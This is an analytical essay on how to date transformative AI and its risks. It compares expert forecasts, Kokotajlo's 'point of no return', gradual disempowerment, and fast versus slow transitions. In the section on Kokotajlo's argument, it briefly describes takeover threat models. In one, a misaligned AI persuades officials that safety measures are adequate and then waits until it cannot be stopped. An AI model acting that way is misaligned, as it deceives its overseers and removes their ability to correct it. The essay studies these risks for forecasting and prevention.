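*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116. These dates seem to show a 69-year delay between capability and deployment.

Sarma and colleagues are mistaken in explaining that the later date includes economic deployment. The survey defined full automation as the point when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". At one point, the RAND report also gives the wrong definition for the 2047 forecast, describing machines that can do *most* professions as well as a typical person.

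Both forecasts are therefore about capability and should be close together. Grace and colleagues found the gap between them surprising and do not know what caused it. The gap was more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one survey.

Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about full automation, people had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that some respondents might have thought about physical work when considering occupations but not tasks, or might have assumed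 that full automation required adoption despite the instruction. If some did assume adoption, the 2116 date mixes capability with deployment in unknown proportions.

Even the 2047 date depends on how the survey question was worded. Half of the respondents estimated the chance that machines would reach the milestone within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The rest estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The 50% date was 2057 in the first group and 2040 in the second. The combined date for machines that could do every task also moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

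### Newer forecasts

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives more recent answers than the 2023 ones, from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel's members were asked when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

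The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it did arrive by then, expected it in 2050. An expert who held both views would give only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, also gave a median chance of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

These dates refer to a different moment from the earlier survey's 2047, although the years look close. To count, a system must be for sale and most of the panel must have recognised it as AGI, so a system that existed only in a laboratory would not qualify. However, the definition leaves out physical work, which the 2023 survey included.

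On average, the panel's experts also gave a 24% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be greater. Together, that is a 35% chance of reaching something like Karnofsky's threshold. Yet the median expert gave only about a 20% chance that the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it suggests that some experts think AI could transform society before most of them would call it AGI.

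Other forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that participants in its 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The participants were about right on AI's benchmark scores that year but underestimated growth in AI companies' revenue.

The expert panel has sometimes underestimated how fast AI would progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one version of the set. This is reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly businesses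 will adopt AI or society will change.

### One company, one country or the world?

A new AI capability appears first in one company. Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for faster research, for example, applied to a single developer and was based on what the company expected. Legal, regulatory or strategic constraints might keep a system inside its developer for some time. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which rival powers refuse to sell their best AI, so world growth does not accelerate even though the technology to do so exists.

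Deployment varies just as much between countries. In Singapore, 64.3% of working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The table below shows when half of working-age people elsewhere would use it if use kept growing at that quarter's pace. The first-quarter figure for developing countries comes from *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (The Star, 2026).

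| Place | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Half of working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% | Early 2027 |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% | Late 2028 |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% | 2034 |
| Developing countries | 15.4% | 16.2% | Early 2037 |

One quarter's growth is a poor basis for a forecast, but the ten-year difference between South Korea and the developing countries suggests how much the date could depend on the place chosen. The gap between rich and poor countries is still growing. The Star reports that it reflects unequal access to electricity, the internet and basic digital skills, which better AI would not automatically provide.

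AI could transform a country before it is widely used there. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that some respondents expected AI and robotics to bring manufacturing back to rich countries. Workers in poorer countries might then lose the chance to move from low-productivity jobs into better ones. AI in foreign factories could upend the economy of a country that depended on exporting clothes, even if few people there used AI.

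## Can the decisive harm come before the transformation?

An analyst can date transformative AI by when it exists, when people use it or when society has changed. Each date describes the progress of AI rather than how long people have to prevent a disaster. People could lose the chance to prevent one well before the transformation, even if the disaster itself comes afterwards.

### The point of no return

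Kokotajlo calls the end of this period the point of no return. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he defines it as the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He had career plans in mind. Someone who expects an AI takeover in 2040 might spend 2027 to 2037 on training and early jobs, but would then be too late to help if nobody could change the outcome after 2035.

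It could be too late even if no AI held political power. A laboratory might have a superhuman AI that it keeps isolated, while nobody knows how to make such a system safe and rivals are about to release their own. Much weaker AI might be earning so much money that nobody can win enough political support to slow its development. Or AI that is good at little except persuasion might have made public debate so tribal that governments and companies won't take the danger seriously. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who made a similar point about climate change and other threats to humanity's future. Ord advised focusing on "the time of action", when people can still do something, rather than on when the event happens.

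The point of no return depends on who is acting and what they can do. Suppose an asteroid will hit Earth in 2060. A space agency that can only nudge it slightly might have to launch by 2040, while one with a much more powerful rocket could wait until 2055. Similarly, an AI company might still be able to shut down a dangerous system after outside researchers have lost all influence over it.

People may also lose influence gradually, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. If their chance of preventing a disaster shrinks by 10% every year, it halves in under seven years but takes about twenty-two years to fall to a tenth of its original value. An analyst who places the point of no return where half of that chance is gone would date it about fifteen years earlier than one who places it where nine-tenths is gone.

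### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return could easily come before economic growth rises noticeably above today's rate, such as to 9% a year or more. That threshold is much lower than Cotra's 20% to 30%.

Writing in 2020, Kokotajlo thought it very unlikely that anything except AI would greatly speed up world growth in the next twenty years. On that view, the acceleration in growth and a point of no return brought about by AI would each come some time after AI acquired the abilities it required. But the two events might require different abilities, and the delays might differ. Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the events to coincide has to show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar.

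Suppose that by 2032 AI can do enough jobs to speed up the economy, but companies take six years to reorganise around it. In 2034, a more advanced system becomes able to win a struggle for political power and does so within a year. The point of no return then comes in 2035, three years before growth speeds up in 2038, even though the abilities needed for growth arrived first. If companies took only two years to reorganise, growth would speed up in 2034, a year before the point of no return.

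Kokotajlo lists several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- a sudden jump in ability: AI goes from doing nothing important to doing almost everything well and cheaply, before the economy has time to respond
- political or military advantage: AI takes power, or helps a group of people take it, before businesses have adopted it widely
- hoarded technology: rival powers keep their best AI to themselves
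- damaged public reasoning: AI persuasion makes it much harder for people to recognise dangers and agree on safeguards
- easier mass destruction: the means to cause a catastrophe spread before AI can speed up the whole economy

The political route is plausible partly because of cost. AI may have to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to automate much of the economy. But a political faction might need only one very capable system, and might be willing to spend a million dollars a day running it. A misaligned AI might not have to seize power if it could persuade officials that existing safety measures were adequate, then wait until nobody was able to stop it.

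In the Center on Long-Term Risk's version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo answers the objection that growth should speed up at least somewhat before the point of no return, because AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic. He supposes, for illustration, that faster growth requires AI to automate 30% of human tasks, and suggests that such a large share could well include the few tasks needed for a point of no return. This reply is reasonable, because growth depends on a broad range of abilities and a catastrophe may not. Kokotajlo agrees that investors might react before the economy does, and considers the market value of leading AI projects a significantly better indicator than world output.

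The argument works best against definitions that require observed growth. Cotra's tenfold-growth test assumes that people use AI wherever it is profitable, so an affordable AI that could run a country would probably count as transformative even if companies adopted it slowly. But an AI that was too expensive for most jobs, or good only at persuasion, could bring about a point of no return even though it would probably fail the test.

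If a definition counts a catastrophe caused by AI as a transformation, the last chance to prevent the catastrophe could still come before the transformation, though the catastrophe itself could not.

### The European empires as a precedent

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the rise of the European empires. By 1700, he writes, they directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They dominated the oceans and had ports and forts all along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output still seemed to be following the same trend as it had since antiquity, and it accelerated only a century and a half later. In his view, non-Western peoples had passed their point of no return by 1700, because preventing Western dominance would have been much harder then than in 1000 or 1500.

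Christiano objected to this precedent because growth had already begun to change by 1700, especially in some of the countries that were building empires. By rough historical estimates, Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. World population growth also doubled, from about 0.09% to 0.18%. These figures measure population rather than output, but the two tended to rise together before the industrial revolution. Someone who watched the leading countries rather than the world average might therefore have had some warning. Kokotajlo takes the objection seriously and came to think that the precedent supported his view less than he had supposed.

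The date of 1700 is also debatable, because China and the Mughal Empire in India were still too strong for any European power to conquer, and they ruled a large share of the world's people. Britain gained control of Bengal only in 1757, and defeated China in the First Opium War in 1842. Both dates still come before the acceleration in world growth, but not before the acceleration in Britain. European diseases also killed much of the population of the Americas, so technology explains only part of the conquest there. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy. He used it mainly to show that a decisive loss of influence before faster growth would be consistent with history.

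### When growth would come first

Christiano expected growth to accelerate first because AI products have a short development cycle. Suppose a substantially better system arrives every two years. If companies adopt each one within six months, it can affect the economy before its successor exists. If adoption takes five years, developers will have produced two better systems by the time the first has its full effect, and either of those could be the dangerous one.

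*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long adoption might take, measured from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this will take less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Delays of that length would favour Kokotajlo's view, since AI could improve a great deal in the meantime. But growth might accelerate well before AI does half of all knowledge work, so Christiano could still be right even if the estimate is accurate.

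Kokotajlo calls his view a strong opinion that he holds lightly. In the essay, he allows that the point of no return might coincide with faster growth or come years after it. It could come after if, for instance, people kept effective control of the AI that automated offices and factories, and a dangerous system appeared only later. In a review of the essay written afterward, he still thought the point of no return would probably come before the faster growth.

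Kokotajlo also thinks growth figures could mislead people about how much warning they would have. He imagines a government that requisitions the country's main computing centres and helps a company build a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too much for most jobs, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the transition would count as slow by Christiano's growth test, but by then people would already have lost their chance to change the outcome.

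In another of his scenarios, companies take years to deploy AI, and the point of no return comes before growth accelerates. Growth eventually jumps from 3% to 300% a year, with no period of 30% growth in between. But people have plenty of warning from smaller failures, rapid research progress and the profits from weaker AI, so anyone who waited for growth to speed up would have ignored much better evidence.

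### Harms that build up gradually

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

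Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments struggle with crises at home.

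A more resilient society might have survived the blackout, although the blackout is the obvious date for this disaster. The damage that made it so destructive built up over more than a decade, and there may be no particular year in which people lost the ability to repair that damage. The collapse would also come before transformative AI, as defined in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, if AI had replaced people in less than half of useful work by then.

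Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the world couldn't recover from one, since most economies recovered within a few years.

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over society without a sudden takeover or any AI seeking power. They call this gradual disempowerment. As AI replaces human workers, for example, governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour have less reason to represent them. AI could also produce more and more of the culture that shapes people's political views. Losses of influence in the economy,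 politics and culture would make one another worse until they became effectively irreversible.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power in this way. If AI takes over people's jobs but earns no wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI earns wages, governments can tax those wages. Davidson thinks that, unless AI is misaligned, a small group of people would more likely end up with most of the power. He guesses that outcomes in which all humans lose power despite technically aligned AI are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But most people would lose their influence even if a small group kept power, so an analyst dating the point of no return has to say whose influence counts.

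Competition might threaten even that small group. Suppose one company lets AI make every decision while its rival waits for human approval. The faster company might win the market, and human control would then disappear even if neither company wanted that. But the rival could also let AI run the business while its owners keep the right to replace the AI and decide how to use the profits. Whether competition removes human control therefore depends partly on how much it costs to keep AI loyal to its owners.

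Davidson also suggests that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and powerful AI could help them solve it. A takeover or coup, by contrast, may become apparent only when it is too late to respond. This is a good reason to prioritise sudden risks, but it assumes that people will recognise the gradual harm while they can still reverse it. They would notice mass unemployment, but they might not notice when their government stopped needing their support. In Davidson's strongest version of the scenario, people increasingly choose AI that plays down the danger, which would make the problem harder to recognise as it grew.

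*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that these gradual scenarios leave out meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make the harm worse. But people who feel that AI threatens their freedom may resist it, and countries with different institutions may take different paths. The criticism is slightly too strong in Kasirzadeh's case, because her diagram of an accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries, though in the 2040 scenario protest only adds to the chaos.

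Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectation of a technological breakthrough. Bank runs are similar, because customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. If a country attacked a rival that it believed was about to build superintelligence, the war could come before transformative AI. It could happen even if the belief was wrong and nobody ever built such a system.

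### Three dates for one risk

A single risk can therefore have at least three important dates. The onset is when the harm begins, the peak is when it is greatest, and the point of no return is when people have lost most of their ability to prevent the worst of it. Suppose an analyst writing at the start of 2027 uses a near period of three years and expects the transition to transformative AI to last from 2040 to 2045. Three imaginary risks might then unfold as follows.

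| Risk | Onset | Point of no return | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | 2029 (near) | 2038 (mid) | 2060 (post-transformation) |
| Sudden takeover by misaligned AI | 2041 (during the transition) | 2039 (mid) | 2041 (during the transition) |
| Collapse after accumulated damage | 2028 (near) | 2035 (mid) | 2037 (mid) |

The takeover becomes almost impossible to prevent two years before it does any harm. With gradual disempowerment, people still have nine years after the harm begins to prevent the worst of it. Other risks may have no point of no return. A wave of AI-assisted fraud, for example, would have an onset and a peak, but banks might always be able to improve their defences and compensate the victims.

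Labelling these three risks by their peaks would place disempowerment after the transformation, the takeover during it and the collapse before it, but the last good chance to prevent each of them comes in the mid period. Work may have to begin in the near period, even on a harm labelled "post-transformation". If an effective safeguard against disempowerment takes nine years to design, agree on and put in place, people must start by 2029, three decades before the harm peaks, to finish before the point of no return in 2038.

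This makes the scores in the four-stage grid easy to misread. Authoritarian rule scores 4 in the near stage and 9 after the transformation, so someone who took the scores as a guide to urgency might leave the problem until later, when a government with advanced AI might be almost impossible to remove. If the scores measured how much people could achieve by acting at each stage, these two scores might be reversed.

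## What if there are several transformations, or none?

Labels such as "pre-transformation" and "post-transformation" work best if AI transforms the world once, and quickly. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), trace the idea of a single sudden break to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge urged people to face up to a coming "Singularity", when AI would rapidly go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Farrell and Shalizi call it a scandal that this idea still shapes debate. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco centres on such an event, and doubts that it should.

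AI might change the economy, science and politics at different times. The changes could also take decades, or never add up to anything as large as the industrial revolution.

### Three paths

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, is about which big change AI will cause first. The candidates include faster economic growth, automated AI research, mass unemployment, more centralised control of armies, and personalised misinformation. Some of these are much smaller than the industrial revolution, so the article uses "transformation" more loosely than Karnofsky did. It describes three hypothetical paths.

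In the first scenario, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough allows it to improve itself very quickly. The world then suddenly has to deal with superintelligence. The pre-transformation world would be much like today's, with similar governments, companies and laws, so an analyst could estimate its risks largely from present conditions.

In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents carry out more and more ambitious tasks and growth speeds up in many industries. People learn by trial and error to manage agents that are roughly as capable as humans. Some people become enormously rich while many others lose their jobs. Research speeds up but still needs human scientists. The intelligence explosion comes later. In this scenario, "pre-transformation" could mean the years before the boom, or all the time before the intelligence explosion, which would include the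 boom, the unemployment and any new technologies from the faster research.

In Forethought's remaining path, "epistemics first", AI changes how people know things before it changes much else. It becomes background infrastructure for finding information, making decisions and coordinating. This might hardly show up in figures for growth or jobs, so an analyst who relied on those figures could still describe society as pre-transformation after AI had come to determine which information people saw and trusted.

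| Path | The world when AGI arrives | What Forethought would prioritise today |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like the present | Preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI is a major political issue, governments struggle to keep up, and different groups may hold power | Rules for human-level AI agents, and a healthy balance of power among people |
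| Epistemics first | People who use the right AI understand their situation far better, unless it misleads them | Ways to tell which AI tools are trustworthy, and plans for ambitious coordination |

A change in how people know things could happen in secret. Lizka, who wrote the article with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, discussed it on the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter there worried that an authoritarian government might get the new tools first and use its better strategic insight to make its power permanent, without the public learning that the tools existed.

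### Why the order might matter

Forethought argues for studying which changes will come first, partly because early changes affect who has power, what people think about AI and which tools they have. These effects alter what will work against later dangers. For example, a treaty that depends on today's governments may be useless if an economic boom has already weakened them.

People today may also have more influence over the early changes, because they can predict those changes better and nobody else will be able to work on them in time. When the later changes arrive, more people will be paying attention to AI, and AI itself may be doing huge amounts of the relevant research. Forethought does not conclude that everyone should work on whatever comes first, because the earliest changes will tend to be small and some later ones need long preparation.

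The order may not be fixed, either. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate, so that they arrive before superintelligence. This would complicate dating risks. An analyst might reasonably label a dangerous AI system as arriving before such tools, but the label would turn out wrong if a funder then paid for the tools and reversed the order.

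Someone might answer that AGI matters most and everything else is a distraction. Forethought regards this as a bet on something close to the silent path, and considers two arguments for it. One is that progress towards AGI may be too fast for companies to develop and spread other important technologies first. The other is that safety researchers would have the most influence in that scenario, because few other people would be working on the problem and the world AGI arrived in would be fairly predictable.

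Forethought finds neither argument very convincing. Against the first, it argues that current systems already seem close to powering important changes, and that technology rarely advances in large jumps. Adoption can be slow, but it can also take off once a product is good enough. Against the second, it sees extra opportunities for influence on the other paths too, and doubts that safety researchers are in practice well placed to help on the silent path. It doesn't think concentrating on AGI is clearly wrong, but suspects the silent path gets too much attention partly because a world like today's is easier to picture.

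Events in 2026 partly support both sides. The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled while the world economy has grown at an ordinary rate, as one would expect early on the silent path. But AI has already changed some fields a great deal. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year, and that a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If an intelligence explosion happened in 2027, mathematics and computer security would already have changed, but most of the economy would not.

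### Do small transformations come before large ones?

If smaller transformations come before a radical one, they give warning of it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who distinguished narrow, broad and radical transformations, left open whether this will happen. In their reading of history, a single critical technology at least began each of the great revolutions: the domestication of plants for agriculture, and steam power for industry. But nuclear weapons transformed warfare without directly leading to broader change, so a narrow transformation need not lead to a larger one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also thought it possible that a sudden technical advance could cause a radical transformation with no smaller one before it, in which case people would need to prepare very differently.

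Steam power may have started the industrial revolution, but clusters of technologies carried it on. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone draw on the work of Robert Ayres, who divided the period since 1770 into five technological transformations:

- 1770 to 1800: coal replaces water power on a large scale
- 1825 to 1850: steam power spreads to textiles and railways
- 1860 to 1900: steel, mechanised manufacturing, electric light, telephones and motors
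- 1930 to 1950: synthetic materials and electronics
- from about 1980: computers combine with telecommunications

Ayres equated the first two transformations with the first industrial revolution. By these dates, 1810 came after one transformation, before the next, and in the middle of the industrial revolution. The first four transformations took up 115 of the 210 years between 1770 and 1980, so a randomly chosen year in that period was slightly more likely to fall within a transformation than between two. The IMF (2025) likewise describes the industrial revolution as the first of several technological revolutions, and expects the full economic impact of AI to take time.

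AI could follow the same pattern. Suppose language models transform office work in the 2030s and cheap robots transform manufacturing and care in the 2050s. Each might be about as important as electricity, and together they might amount to another industrial revolution. A war in 2045 would fall between the two, and calling it "pre-transformation" would hide that the first had already happened.

### Months or decades

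A transition that began in 2035 would take up 1% of the fifty years from 2030 to 2080 if it lasted six months, and 80% if it lasted forty years. With the longer transition, any danger that arises at a steady rate would fall mostly inside it. If the annual chance of war between great powers were 1%, the chance of such a war during the transition would be 0.5% over six months and 33% over forty years.

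If a war broke out in 2055, while AI was remaking the economy, a scheme with only "before" and "after" would have no category for it. An analyst who dates the transformation from the start of the transition would put the war after it, and one who dates it from the end would put the war before it. In either case, a reader couldn't tell from the label that the war broke out during the transition.

The four-stage scheme does better because it gives the transition its own column. But if that column covers forty years, it groups a crisis in 2036, when few people have adjusted to the new technology, with one in 2074, when most have grown up with it. The column would probably need to be divided, much as Ayres divided industrialisation.

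A transition that lasts only months makes risks easier to date than a longer one would, since nearly every date falls clearly "before" or "after" it. Those two categories might still leave out most of the risk. If people are most likely to lose control of AI while its abilities are rising fastest, those few months could be more dangerous than the decades on either side.

Speed can also make a smaller transformation more harmful. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI might match the effects of electricity in much less time. Earlier technologies also put people out of work, but entrepreneurs had time to find new uses for those workers' labour. Entrepreneurs might not have that time if the same change took only a few years.

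### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it will change society as earlier technologies did, through a long process of adoption. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

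Narayanan and Kapoor expected transformative economic and social effects to take decades. Researchers must first invent a method, then companies must build products with it, and then people and organisations must adopt the products and adapt to them. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not remove the later delays. Their essay describes a future in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but people remain in charge, and more and more of their work consists of controlling AI. They wrote only "We do not know" about what might follow. They compared themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

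Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, added that the effects would be gradual even if AI's abilities kept advancing rapidly. Critics had pressed them to describe 2035, 2045 or whichever year the world would be transformed. They declined because they thought such scenarios made sense only to people who already expected superintelligence. Someone who accepts their view can therefore use the label "mid" but can't give a date for the end of the mid period.

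Their most recent statement puts more emphasis on how much AI could change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's abilities will.

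The quadrant in the title comes from a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles between AI and its effects on society. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials will delay new drugs even if AI speeds up their discovery, but they also ask how regulators could make testing faster.

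This is less of a reversal than it may sound. The 2025 essay already referred to transformative effects, and a "general-purpose technology" is something like electricity, which falls short of Karnofsky's threshold. Their treatment of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, has changed more. In 2025 they said little about it because they did not think it would lead to superintelligence. Now they plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement regularly. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents had produced from open-ended research.

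If they are right, forecasting when AI will transform society depends heavily on forecasting how institutions will change. A new law on drug trials could let AI transform medicine years sooner, without any improvement in AI itself. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, largely agrees, but warns that organisations which redesign themselves quickly can break controls they later wish they had kept.

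### The case for a fast transition

The AI Futures Project published the main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in 2025. The project's members had already written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The reply predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

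The AI Futures Project also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project objects that these are the most cautious users, and that the boldest will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor had also pointed out that many people use AI only occasionally. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could settle a country's tariffs in one session with a chatbot.

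The two sides are partly talking about different transformations. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with the whole economy, where the number of hours people use AI matters. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models heavily, so slow adoption by hospitals would not delay an intelligence explosion inside AI companies. AI research could be transformed by 2030 and medicine not until 2060, in which case each side would have been right about the part it knew best. They would still disagree about whether the AI of 2030 could remove the obstacles in medicine.

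In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both sides expect AI progress to be continuous. The *AI 2027* group thinks it will accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research and radically transform the world within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year. The AI Futures Project compares its own forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Even a very fast transition may therefore have no clear start date.

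Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. This is a reason not to average competing forecasts. An analyst who gives equal weight to a transition in 2030 and one in 2070 should plan for both dates rather than for 2050, which neither side has argued for.

### If the threshold is never crossed

A transition still counts if it is slow. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a broad range of human tasks and growing portions of whole occupations. Automation on that scale might well reach Karnofsky's threshold eventually. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks that their best arguments concern the speed and scale of change rather than its direction, and that none is decisive.

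Others have stronger doubts. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or even whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. But AI could transform the world without being superintelligent, so the threshold could be crossed even if Newport is right. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* is more relevant. It predicts that AI will be transformative only in the way the internet was, by raising productivity and changing habits, although it does not rule out explosive growth. AI's abilities have advanced enormously since then, but world economic growth has not yet accelerated.

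If AI's impact never exceeds the internet's, or if a lasting ban or a global catastrophe halts its development, the mid period never ends and every later risk is a mid-period risk. The world would still not be safe, because any constant annual risk adds up over time.

The scores in the last column of a risk grid are conditional on a transformation taking place. If an analyst sees a 70% chance of a transformation this century, and a 20% chance that permanent authoritarian rule would follow it, the chance of reaching that outcome by this route is 14%. Reading the 20% as an overall forecast would overstate that chance by almost half.

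No matter how long the threshold had gone uncrossed, nobody could confirm that it would never be crossed. In 2070, after decades of 3% growth, "mid" might still be the right label for the present, and analysts could still disagree about whether the period would last five more years or forever.

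## How far do the stage labels move when the definition changes?

A worked example shows how far stage labels can move when analysts agree about every event of the next twenty years but define transformative AI differently. Its dates are illustrative, not forecasts.

### One future, three definitions

In this example, the near period ends with 2028. In 2029, an AI company fully automates its own research. In 2033, AI becomes able to do half of all paid work. In 2045, the world economy begins to grow ten times as fast as it does now. Each event matches a type of test that people have proposed for transformative AI, so an analyst could treat any of them as its arrival.

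Four disasters happen in the same future. In 2028, terrorists release a pathogen that AI helped them design. In 2031, a small group uses AI to seize power in a major country. Mass job loss follows in 2035, and in 2040 a regime permanently entrenches itself. The table dates each disaster by when the harm occurs, but an analyst could instead use the point of no return.

| Risk | Automated AI research (2029) | Half of paid work (2033) | Tenfold growth (2045) |
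|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pathogen, 2028 | Near | Near | Near |
| AI-enabled seizure of power, 2031 | Post-transformation | Mid | Mid |
| Mass job loss, 2035 | Post-transformation | Post-transformation | Mid |
| Permanently entrenched regime, 2040 | Post-transformation | Post-transformation | Mid |
| Length of the mid period | Less than a year | About four years | About sixteen years |

An analyst who uses automated research as the threshold for transformation lists no mid-period risks. One who uses tenfold growth lists no post-transformation risks, because all four disasters have already happened by that point. Someone who saw only the second list might wrongly conclude that the world would be safe after the transformation.

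A risk's label changes between two definitions whenever the risk falls between their threshold dates. Moving the threshold from 2029 to 2033 relabels only the seizure of power. Moving it from 2033 to 2045 also relabels the job loss and the regime. The pathogen keeps its label because the near period ends on a calendar date and all three thresholds come after 2028.

A steady annual risk also adds up to more over a longer mid period. A 1% annual chance of a great-power war comes to about 4% over the four-year mid period and 15% over the sixteen-year one.

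The four-stage scheme gives the transition its own column, which adds another possible label. If the transition lasts five years from each threshold, the seizure of power falls during the transition when the threshold is automated research. The job loss then comes after the transition that starts in 2029, during the one that starts in 2033, and before the one that starts in 2045, so its label is different under every definition.

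### When the dates are uncertain

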